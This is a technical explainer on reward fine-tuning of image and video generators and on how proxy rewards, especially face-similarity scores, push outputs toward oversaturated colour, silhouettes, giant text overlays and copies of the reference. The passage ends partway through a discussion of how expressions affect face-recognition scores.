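# Reward hacking in image and video generators trained to resemble a reference

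## How learned rewards are used to train image and video generators

An image or video generator is a neural network that turns a text description, often together with a supplied image or video, into new images or videos. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images or videos. This produces the base model, which can generate plausible pictures of almost anything. Many developers then add a second, much shorter round of training called reward fine-tuning, in which a program scores the generator's outputs and the training adjusts the network to raise the scores. The score is a proxy reward, a number that a computer can calculate and that stands in for what people want from the output.

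Some proxy rewards, called similarity rewards, measure how closely the output resembles a reference the user supplied, such as a photo of a face, the first frame of a video or a picture to edit. They address a real defect in generated videos, where people gradually look less like the photo the video started from. But they also allow reward hacking, in which training raises the score in ways that make the output worse. For example, a face may keep the photo's expression even when the prompt describes a different one, an edit may change nothing, or a video may barely move.

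### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models, and both learn to undo noise. In the flow-matching version, as Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, set it out, training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

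Here $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives only the mixture and learns to predict the velocity, $\epsilon - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction.

Generation runs the process in reverse. A sampler starts from pure noise, computes the velocity, takes a small step against it, and repeats this a few dozen times to produce a picture. At any step, subtracting $t$ times the predicted velocity from $x_t$ gives a guess at the finished picture, which is blurry early and sharp near the end. Some of the training methods below depend on this guess.

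Early generation steps form a picture's outlines and later ones add its textures, and *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) bases its training method on this order. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) saw the same order in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* when they switched off their fine-tuned weights for ten steps at a time. The early steps mostly determined what the picture contained, and the late steps mostly determined its fine detail.

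Video generators work the same way, but on a compressed version of the clip. In the usual design, described in *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an encoder shrinks the video in space and time, a transformer removes noise from the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

Conditioning determines what the picture shows. The prompt, converted to numbers, goes into the network as an extra input at every step, typically through attention layers that let each patch of the picture use information from the words. A reference can be supplied in a similar way. Li and colleagues describe image-to-video generation as sampling a video from $p(v \mid c_{\text{text}}, I_{\text{ref}})$, where the first frame must approximately equal the reference image and the remaining frames should supply the motion. In video editing, the reference is a whole source clip,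 and the output should keep its layout and movement while carrying out the instruction.

A generator conditioned on a reference can still lose the likeness. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how small errors build up from frame to frame until the person no longer looks like the first frame. The problem is worst when the face is small in the photo and the prompt calls for jumping or turning. These failures make it appealing to score the likeness directly.

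### Putting a judgement into a number

A few goals can be scored with a simple rule. To train a generator to draw the right number of objects, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of one minus the relative error in the count, so a picture of three apples earns 0.75 if the prompt specifies four. Most of what people want from a picture cannot be scored this way, so researchers train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate human judgements.

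ImageReward is an early and influential one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank several images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 comparisons between pairs. For a prompt $T$, a preferred image $x_i$ and a less preferred $x_j$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T,x_i) - f(T,x_j)\big)$$

where $f$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred image's score pulls ahead of the other's. On prompts held back from training, ImageReward picked the image that people preferred in 65% of comparisons. That is not much above a coin toss, but two human annotators also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, and the best of the older automatic scores in the same test managed 58%.

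Reward models have since grown larger. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls ImageReward and its contemporaries HPS and PickScore "classical", and lists UnifiedReward among the recent reward models built on large multimodal language models. Using a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images with text and answers in text, as a source of rewards also dates back to 2023. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) had a VLM describe each generated picture and rewarded the generator when the description matched the prompt.

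Judging whether two photos show the same person requires a different kind of network. A face-recognition network converts a photo into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that photos of one person land close together. ArcFace, introduced by Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), produces 512 numbers per face. Scaling each embedding vector to length 1 places it on a sphere in 512 dimensions, where two embeddings can differ only by the angle between them. The cosine of that angle, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it equals the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine similarity between two face embeddings is called the face similarity, or FaceSim.

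The arrangement on the sphere comes from training the network to sort photos by person, with one central direction for each person. ArcFace makes this task harder by adding a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a photo and its own person's centre before computing the loss. To reduce the loss, the network then has to pull photos of the same person close together. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, Deng and colleagues measured an average of 28 degrees between a photo and its own person's centre, and 67 degrees between that centre and the nearest other one. The corresponding cosines are well separated, at roughly 0.88 and 0.40.

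Deng and colleagues also found that differences in pose and age significantly widen the angle between photos of the same person, which narrows the gap between same-person and different-person pairs. A low FaceSim may therefore mean that the image shows a different person, or the right person with their head turned.

### From score to training signal

A reward model is a neural network, so calculus can show which small change in each pixel would raise its score. Backpropagation can then extend this calculation to the generator's weights. The generator makes a picture by running the same network dozens of times, and the signal has to travel back through these steps. For Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that doing this naively would need about a terabyte of GPU memory. They cut this to 15 gigabytes by training small add-on matrices (LoRA)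 in place of the full weights and by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them. But within two passes through the training data, the generator produced the same image for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, avoids this by sending the signal back through a random number of steps between 0 and 50.

Two other methods from 2023 shorten the gradient's path even more. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published along with ImageReward, runs most of a 40-step generation without tracking gradients, stops at a random point after step 30, predicts the finished picture from there and trains on that picture's score. Before step 30, the scores did not reliably separate good pictures from bad. DRaFT, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), completes the picture but sends the gradient back through only the last $K$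 of 50 steps. Clark and colleagues found that $K = 1$ improved the reward most for a given amount of computing time. Xu and colleagues, however, had found that training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results. Details such as the use of LoRA may explain the difference.

These methods are still used when the reward is a similarity score. Shen and colleagues use ArcFace cosine similarity as the reward and backpropagate through the last four steps of an eight-step video generator. They reason that likeness depends on fine detail, which the late steps control, and that leaving the early steps alone protects the overall motion.

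Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs only the score itself. In 2023 Fan and Lee treated each denoising step as a decision and used reinforcement learning to make a diffusion model match its training data more closely. Black and colleagues built on that work with DDPO. Their sampler adds a little randomness at every step, so the next state comes from a bell curve around the network's prediction, and its probability is easy to compute. Once the finished picture has been scored, training raises the probability of each step that led to it, in proportion to the score. No gradient has to pass through the reward, so DDPO can use any reward that returns a number. Black and colleagues trained one generator to produce pictures with small JPEG files. DDPO learns less efficiently, however, and Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster on a score for aesthetic quality.

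The current form of this approach borrows GRPO, an algorithm from the training of language models. For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates a group of $G$ images and grades each against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of image $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes images with a positive grade more likely and those with a negative grade less likely. Flow-matching models normally add no randomness after the starting noise, which limits exploration, so Liu and colleagues replaced the sampler with one that adds noise during sampling but keeps the same distribution of images at every time $t$. They also cut sampling during training from 40 steps to 10. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%.

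Shen and colleagues rejected group comparison for face videos because videos that start from the same first frame are so similar that ranking them provides little information.

The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of images, one preferred to the other, without an explicit reward model. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the version for diffusion models. Training adds noise to both images and compares how well the generator and a frozen copy of the base model remove it. The loss falls when the generator has improved on the frozen copy more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Researchers have also used DPO to preserve faces in personalised videos. Shen and colleagues object that a clip may be preferred for its sharpness or beauty rather than its likeness,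 and the ranking alone doesn't show which.

The newest family of methods uses neither the long chain of gradients nor the step-by-step probabilities. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates images with any sampler, scores them, and adds fresh noise to the finished images. It then uses ordinary velocity training, except that the loss pulls the predicted velocity towards images with high scores and pushes it away from those with low ones. It needs to store only the finished images and their scores. In direct comparisons, the method was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, and it reached 0.98 on GenEval within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Choi and colleagues later showed that DiffusionNFT is a special case of a simpler method, which multiplies the velocity loss by the reward and adds a second term to keep the network near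 an anchor such as the base model.

Group-based reinforcement learning and the velocity methods are the leading approaches in 2026 research. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers following Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, and *Flow-Factory* (2026) implements several of the variants in one code base. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity. Choi and colleagues tested their recipe on text-to-image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation and found that it matched or outperformed the step-by-step methods they compared, with less compute. Companies may train their commercial generators differently from the methods in this published research.

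### The KL penalty

Whichever method raises the score, researchers often add a charge for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the fine-tuned model's distribution of outputs $p$, it is the average, over outputs drawn from $p$, of $\log\big(p(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x)\big)$, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Training then maximises

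$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

The proof is to collect both terms under a single average, which turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$ plus a constant. This is largest when $p$ equals $p^*$.

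$\beta$ sets the penalty, in units of reward, for departing from the base model. Suppose the reward is FaceSim, and the base model produces two clips equally often, one scoring 0.7 and the other 0.8. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model produces the second clip 2.7 times as often as the first. At $\beta = 0.01$, the ratio is about 22,000. A very large $\beta$ leaves the base model almost unchanged, while a $\beta$ near zero concentrates nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce. An output with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, but a rare one can become common if its score is high enough. The reward in the exponent is still the flawed proxy, so whether the penalty prevents reward hacking has to be tested experimentally.

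Nobody can compute this divergence directly for whole images, so the methods penalize it at each generation step. For Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues derived a closed form in which the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the fine-tuned model's velocity and the base model's. Shen and colleagues use the same squared difference. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes the penalty as an anchor that preserves the generator's general abilities while it adapts to the reward.

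Summing penalties along the sampling path is not quite the same as penalizing the final distribution, because the finished image can depend on the starting noise. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) removes the discrepancy with a "memoryless" sampler, which adds enough noise along the way to eliminate that dependence. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) gives this as a sufficient condition for training to reach $p^*$, with $\beta$ set to 1. For other samplers, and for runs as short as the 100 updates that Shen and colleagues used, $p^*$ is better read as the direction in which training moves the model than as the distribution it reaches.

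## How generators exploit imperfect rewards

### When a proxy is hackable

Some errors in a proxy reward are harmless. If a reward model scored every picture ten points too high, training would go exactly the same way. The harm begins when the proxy puts two generators in the wrong order, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built the first formal definition of reward hacking on that idea. They consider a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and write $J(\pi)$ for the reward it earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the available policies include some pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

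$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Training that moves a generator from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. This proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 even though the owner would value that at 2. A proxy that also counts the bedroom is safe, because the one omitted room, the kitchen, is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

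That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both the proxy reward and the owner's reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy reward and 1 on the owner's, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

An image generator is like the random robot. It produces each possible picture with some probability, and training can shift those probabilities by any amount. Skalse and colleagues proved, for finite environments, that two non-constant rewards are unhackable over such a continuous range of policies only if they rank all the policies identically. For a generator that makes one picture per prompt, the proxy must therefore equal the true reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. ImageReward falls far short of this condition, since it agrees with people on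 only 65% of comparisons.

By this definition practically every reward in use is hackable, so the label is less informative than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that we cannot tell from the label whether the trained policy does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the base policy, the one that training starts from. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulator example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down once training optimises for speed.

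Papers on image generation usually apply a looser standard, counting any visible damage that comes with a higher score as reward hacking.

### What happens to the pictures

The most systematic experiment so far is by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that builds pictures token by token instead of by removing noise, for about 3,000 steps under four reward settings:

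- HPS, a model of human preference that favours attractive pictures;
- Grounding DINO (GDino), an object detector that checks for the things the prompt names;
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether picture and prompt match;
- HPS and GDino together.

Each training run mostly improved the kind of score it was trained for, judging by other scores that were tracked but not used as rewards. With GDino or ORM as the reward, scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains but did not remove either bias.

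HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while GDino and ORM training produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Pictures from all four settings contained structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Whether training left the generators worse than they started depended on model size, according to WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the pictures. The 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro improved overall under every reward, and even its realism grade rose. For the 7-billion-parameter version, HPS training raised the aesthetic grade from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and the overall grade from 0.469 to 0.451. Because that model ended up worse overall, the run meets the stricter definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, at least by GPT-4o's judgement. The other three settings left the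 overall grade unchanged or higher. Much of what the study calls reward hacking is therefore damage that accompanied a net improvement.

To find out why the structural errors remained after training, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with visible errors, and checked which of the two each reward model scored higher. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

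| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

A coin toss would get 0.5. HPS is barely better than that, and Aesthetic Score prefers the flawed picture more often than not.

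ArtifactReward, in the last row, is their remedy. It uses an existing vision-language model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the model's probability of answering "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues used software to rewrite the question repeatedly, using about 200 labelled pictures, rather than retraining the model. The initial question was one vague line. An optimised version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

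Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the large model's realism grade from 0.47 to 0.66 and its overall grade to 0.488, above the untrained model's. The aesthetic grade fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. ArtifactReward is still a proxy. It scored the flawed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a generator trained harder on it could exploit it as well.

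### Why each reward fails in its own way

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offers a useful way to think about these differences. A reward compresses everything people care about in a picture into one number, so many pictures end up with the same score. Training does not favour the good ones among them, and drifts towards whichever are easiest to produce. The ties in the table measure these shared scores directly. GDino and ORM gave a broken picture and a sound one exactly the same score in about seven pairs out of ten.

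A generator can easily raise a preference or aesthetic reward by changing surface features. People who compare pictures tend to choose the more colourful one, so a reward model trained on their choices learns that colour predicts approval. This is true of ordinary pictures, but a generator that keeps adding colour to raise its reward produces oversaturated images, as in the HPS runs. An aesthetic score also does not depend on whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for.

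Prompt-matching rewards have the opposite gap, since they check content and depend little on how it looks. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a generator was trained with instruction-following as the only reward. Long, detailed prompts worked as intended, but when a short prompt only named objects, the generator tended to draw a black shadow of them. A silhouette of a dog satisfies the prompt "a dog". Detailed prompts presumably prevented this because a shadow cannot satisfy a request for a particular colour or material.

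Their fix multiplies the two concerns instead of adding them:

$$R = \text{InstructionFollowing} \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times \text{Quality})$$

The silhouette and visual quality scores both run from 0 to 1. A perfect silhouette with no visual quality used to earn a reward of 1 and now earns 0.4, so the generator has much to gain by drawing the subject properly. A beautiful picture of the wrong thing earns nothing, whereas simply adding the two scores could still reward its quality.

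Text-legibility rewards are narrower still. In the usual version, which Wang and Yu (2025) describe in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, a text-recognition program reads the picture and the reward is

$$r = \max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\ 0)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested and $N_e$ is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the result. A shop sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" earns 0.75. The formula contains nothing about the size of the letters, or about whether there is still a shop. Large letters are easier for the program to read, and Wang and colleagues list unnatural, gigantic text overlays among the known hacks. Developers can dilute the incentive by mixing rewards. *DeepGen 1.0* (2026), for example, describes a mix that leans towards text recognition for prompts that ask for writing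 and towards human preference for the rest.

A similarity reward has the same kind of flaw, because a copy of the reference can score as well as a new picture of the same person.

### Loss of variety

Reward fine-tuning also makes pictures resemble one another. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL, which sends the gradient through one late generation step, and used a version of HPS as the reward. As the score rose, the faces grew more alike and the same spots of light kept appearing in the background. They measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of five pictures generated from the same prompt, and it fell steadily during training.

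Even a flawless reward model could make a generator's pictures less varied. The reward scores each picture on its own, so five near-identical pictures get the same total score as five different ones of the same quality. Without a KL penalty, training favours repeating the best-scoring picture. A user who asks for five pictures wants a choice, but scores for individual pictures don't measure how much the pictures differ.

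Some remedies therefore score the pictures for a prompt as a group. DiverseGRPO, one of the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, sorts these pictures into clusters by content and gives smaller bonuses to pictures in larger clusters. It increased a measure of diversity by 13–18% at matched quality.

Sorokin and colleagues instead switched models partway through generation. The base model runs the early steps, which settle composition and pose, and the fine-tuned model runs the rest. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the variety measure was 0.23 when each model ran 20 of the 40 steps, compared with 0.15 when the fine-tuned model ran them all. The reward used in training fell from 39.3 to 37.0, but a separate score for how well pictures match their prompts rose from 32.0 to 33.7, so the fine-tuned model had evidently gained part of its higher reward by following prompts less closely.

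ImageReFL, a version of ReFL, learns to improve noised real photographs and needs the fine-tuned weights only for the last 5 or 10 steps. In a study with 20 participants, it won 69–77% of comparisons with ordinary ReFL on diversity. On attractiveness, it was preferred in three of four set-ups but won only 46% of comparisons in the fourth.

### Where the fault lies

Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on the reward model and how much on the training procedure around it.

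Flawed reward models are the best-supported cause of these failures. The kind of damage depends on the reward, as we would expect if training exploits each reward's particular gaps. The reward models in Hong and colleagues' test could not reliably tell intact pictures from broken ones, and adding a reward that could tell them apart made the pictures more realistic. Janus-Pro has no denoising steps, so its failures can't come from the way noise is added or removed.

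Wang and Yu blame the sampler for part of the trouble in flow-matching models. At each step, Flow-GRPO's randomised sampler should remove some of the old noise and add the same amount of new noise, but the two only balance when the steps are very small. For a step of size $\Delta t$ from noise level $t$, with added randomness $\sigma_t$, the actual noise level afterwards is

$$\sqrt{(t-\Delta t)^2 + \frac{(\sigma_t \Delta t)^2}{t} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t^2 \Delta t}{2t}\right)^2}$$

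when it should be $t-\Delta t$. With ten evenly spaced steps and Flow-GRPO's usual setting, the last step alone leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08, on a scale where pure noise has 1. The finished picture should have none. The reward model then scores grainy pictures, and may rank them by their grain.

Wang and Yu replaced the sampler with one that keeps the noise at the scheduled level. Training on aesthetic and preference rewards became faster and reached higher scores. Rewards based on detecting objects or reading text also rose faster, but ended at about the same level. This fits their explanation, since grain should disturb aesthetic judgements more than object counts. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, confirmed the original sampler's excess noise but also proved that Wang and Yu's sampler is biased and produces too little variation. Their own sampler needed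 13–53% less training time to match the best earlier results.

These experiments show that noise makes the reward signal less accurate. They are weaker evidence that noise causes reward hacking, although Liu and colleagues list the corrected sampler among the remedies for it. The sampler's main measured benefit is that the generator reaches a higher proxy reward, and reaches it sooner. If the reward model gives higher scores to oversaturated pictures, the corrected sampler could make the generator learn to produce them sooner.

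Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, point to giving every denoising step the same final reward as a source of reward hacking. Early on, the picture is nearly all noise, and the final score is a poor measure of whether a particular step was good. Near the end, the composition is fixed, and the generator can raise the score only by exaggerating details. They therefore use the preference reward only in the middle of generation. They reward early steps for moving away from the starting noise and penalize late steps for departing from the base model's picture.

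To compare methods fairly, Yan and colleagues trained each one until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then compared the other measures. By that point, DDPO, which gives all steps the same reward, had become worse than the base model on prompt matching and diversity, while their method had not. Their method scored 49 on FID, a distance between sets of images where lower is better, and DDPO scored 95.

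But their method also includes a bonus for exploration and a pull towards the base model, either of which might reduce hacking whether or not the theory of stages is right. In a separate test with PickScore as the reward, a variant with a fixed exploration reward at every stage achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain in aesthetic score, but only a third of its gain on a diversity measure. Some degradation also remained late in training.

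Reward hacking can occur without either of these flaws, though a better sampler and better-targeted rewards may reduce the damage. ReFL doesn't use Flow-GRPO's sampler, and it passes the gradient through a single late step instead of rewarding all steps equally. The pictures Sorokin and colleagues generated with it still converged on similar faces and the same spots of light.

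## Why rewarding similarity favours copying

People who give a generator a photo of a face usually want to keep the person's features, such as the shape of the nose, but change the expression, head angle and lighting. A similarity reward compares the output with the whole photo, so it can rise when the output keeps the expression, angle and lighting too.

### What counts as over-adherence

An output over-adheres to its reference when it leaves out a change that the prompt requests, or that would happen naturally in the scene, even though the generator could have made the change and still shown the same person, with lower similarity. For example, if the photo shows a woman with a neutral face and the prompt says that she bursts out laughing, a video in which her mouth stays shut over-adheres. If she laughs but looks like someone else, the video has a different fault, which is that it fails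 to preserve her identity.

The definition sets no upper limit on FaceSim. A score of 0.9 is fine if the photo already shows what the user wants, but 0.7 can be too high if the user wants a scream. Shen and colleagues describe the symptoms in video as stiff faces, missing expressions and a poor response to the prompt. They use "copy-paste" for cases where a person in the video keeps the first frame's expression throughout.

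Over-adherence is harder to judge when the prompt asks for stillness. If the prompt asks for a man posing motionless for a portrait, a nearly static video does what the user asked, and it over-adheres only if it also loses natural changes such as blinking. Shen and colleagues allow for this by asking their automated judge whether the amount of facial motion suits the content, but FaceSim has no such allowance.

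A base model may also produce stiff videos before any reward fine-tuning. The same judge flagged 7% of the videos from a base model. Those videos may over-adhere, but reward hacking can't be the cause, because the model hadn't yet been trained on the reward. Base models also differ widely in how much their videos move. On dynamic degree, a benchmark score for motion, Shen and colleagues' in-house model started at 8.9 and the open model Wan 2.2 5B at 27.8. To show reward hacking, a study therefore has to compare a generator with its own base model on the same prompts.

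Three other failures can look similar:

| Failure | What the outputs resemble | A test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-adherence | The reference supplied with the request | Ask for a new expression, and the old one stays |
| Identity drift | The reference at first, then less and less | FaceSim falls from the first frame to the last |
| Mode collapse | One another | Change the prompt or the reference, and the output hardly changes |
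| Memorisation | Pictures in the training data | Supply a brand-new photo, and an old picture appears anyway |

Similarity rewards are meant to correct identity drift, and over-adherence results when they correct it too far. Over-adherence is easier to confuse with mode collapse than with identity drift, because ten over-adherent videos made from one photo also look alike. Using photos of ten different people distinguishes the two, because over-adherent videos will show all ten, each stuck in the pose of their own photo.

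### The argument

The case that a similarity reward leads to copying rests on four claims:

1. The score is highest for the reference itself.
2. The embedding retains some information about expression, pose and lighting.
3. Nothing else in the reward depends on expression or movement.
4. Training is strong enough to find the outputs that score highest.

If all four claims are true, then among outputs that show the right person equally well, those that keep the photo's expression and pose tend to score higher. No other part of the reward offsets this advantage, so training makes those outputs more common. Any of the claims can be false, and most proposed remedies work by making one of them false.

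### A copy gets the highest possible score

A generator that returns the reference photo earns a FaceSim of 1, the highest possible score.

A real new photo of the same person scores much lower than a copy of the reference. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) compared one photo of each of 240 people with 24 others of the same person, leaving out near-duplicates. The ArcFace similarity averaged 0.677, compared with 0.011 for photos of different people. An output that gets the identity right therefore scores about two thirds of the way from a stranger to a perfect copy. The last third depends on things that vary between photos of one person, such as age, pose, lighting and image quality. A generator pushed past 0.68 is probably being rewarded for matching some of those as well.

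The same problem affects image editing. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FED-Bench* that a test of expression editing that relies heavily on fidelity gives an exceptionally high score to an editor that returns the source picture unchanged.

But an image can also score well without being a copy. Many different images can have nearly the same embedding, and some of them don't look much like the person. Cheng and colleagues compared programs that put a target person's face into someone else's picture. An older program, InSwapper, scored 0.715, which is higher than a real photo of the target scored, while their own method scored 0.601. But human raters judged their result to be more like the target in 98% of the comparisons between the two. (Raters picked the same image for likeness and for realism in 87% of all trials, so realism may explain part of that preference.) InSwapper's results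 kept most of the jawline of the picture they were pasted into, and the recognition score hardly reflected this. A similarity reward can therefore encourage not only copies but also faces that score well and don't look much like the person to human viewers.

The claim also requires a single reference. If the reward averages the similarity to many photos of the person, the best embedding points in the average direction of the photos' embeddings, and reproducing any one photo no longer earns the maximum reward. One of Shen and colleagues' remedies uses this effect.

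### Face recognition is not blind to expression

Researchers train face-recognition networks to ignore expression, but this training doesn't fully succeed. A frozen face can therefore score higher than a laughing one, which rewards the generator for freezing the face.

Decent evidence supports the objection. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) compared recognition systems on Multi-PIE, a collection of photos of people making different expressions. The systems had neutral photos of each person on file. An ArcFace network missed only about 1% of true matches across the expressions, while an older system missed 59% of the screaming faces. *Expressively Controllable Talking Face Generation via Identity-Aware AU Conditioning and Neutral-Reference Debiasing* (2026) measured the ArcFace similarity between generated talking faces and the photo they were based on. It averaged 0.82 when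 that photo was neutral and 0.81 when it was expressive.

Neither result settles the matter. A recognition system only checks whether the score is above a threshold. If a scream lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.75 and the threshold is 0.4, the system still recognises the face. A reward uses the score itself, so the same scream lowers the reward by 0.20. The figures of 0.82 and 0.81 are averages for two kinds of reference photo, so they don't compare a face that keeps the photo's expression with one that changes it.

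Peña, Morales and colleagues (2020) came closer to the relevant comparison in *Facial Expressions as a Vulnerability in Face Recognition*. They used laboratory photos of 230 people, each making every expression once, with uniform lighting and a controlled pose. They measured the straight-line distance between the embedding of each person's neutral face and those of their other expressions. For vectors of length 1, a distance $d$ corresponds to a cosine similarity of $1 - d^2/2$. The third column below applies that formula to the results for a network trained with the ArcFace loss, assuming its embeddings have length 1. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the network had to pick out the right person from a large set of photos.

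| Expression compared with neutral | Average distance | Approximate cosine similarity | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.51 | 0.87 | 99.7% |
| Sadness | 0.53 | 0.86 | 100% |
| Happiness | 0.55 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Fear | 0.56 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Anger | 0.59 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Disgust | 0.65 | 0.79 | 99.3% |

The network recognised nearly everyone, but its similarity scores still varied with expression. Expression does not explain the whole drop from 1, because two neutral photos of the same person would not score exactly 1 either. The collection has only one neutral photo per person, so that part of the drop cannot be measured. The difference between the scores for surprise and disgust, about 0.08 with the people, lighting and pose held steady, is safer evidence of the effect of expression. Scores between different people barely changed with expression.

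Other studies find the same general pattern but differ on some emotions. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) found that non-neutral expressions made recognition worse for both ArcFace and an older network, although smiling faces did better than average. According to the review *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), good systems tolerate slight changes in expression, but extreme expressions can make them reject the right person. The review lists sadness and disgust among the more disruptive expressions, whereas sadness was one of the least disruptive in the table above. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026) reports quite low ArcFace accuracy on synthetic faces with random expressions. This is weaker evidence because a program that generates faces may change the identity along with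 the expression.

The training data may explain much of this, because a network can hardly learn to ignore an expression that is rare in its training photos. Peña and colleagues ran expression-detection software on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of millions of photos used to train recognition networks. The software labelled 84% of the faces neutral, 6% happy and almost none afraid.

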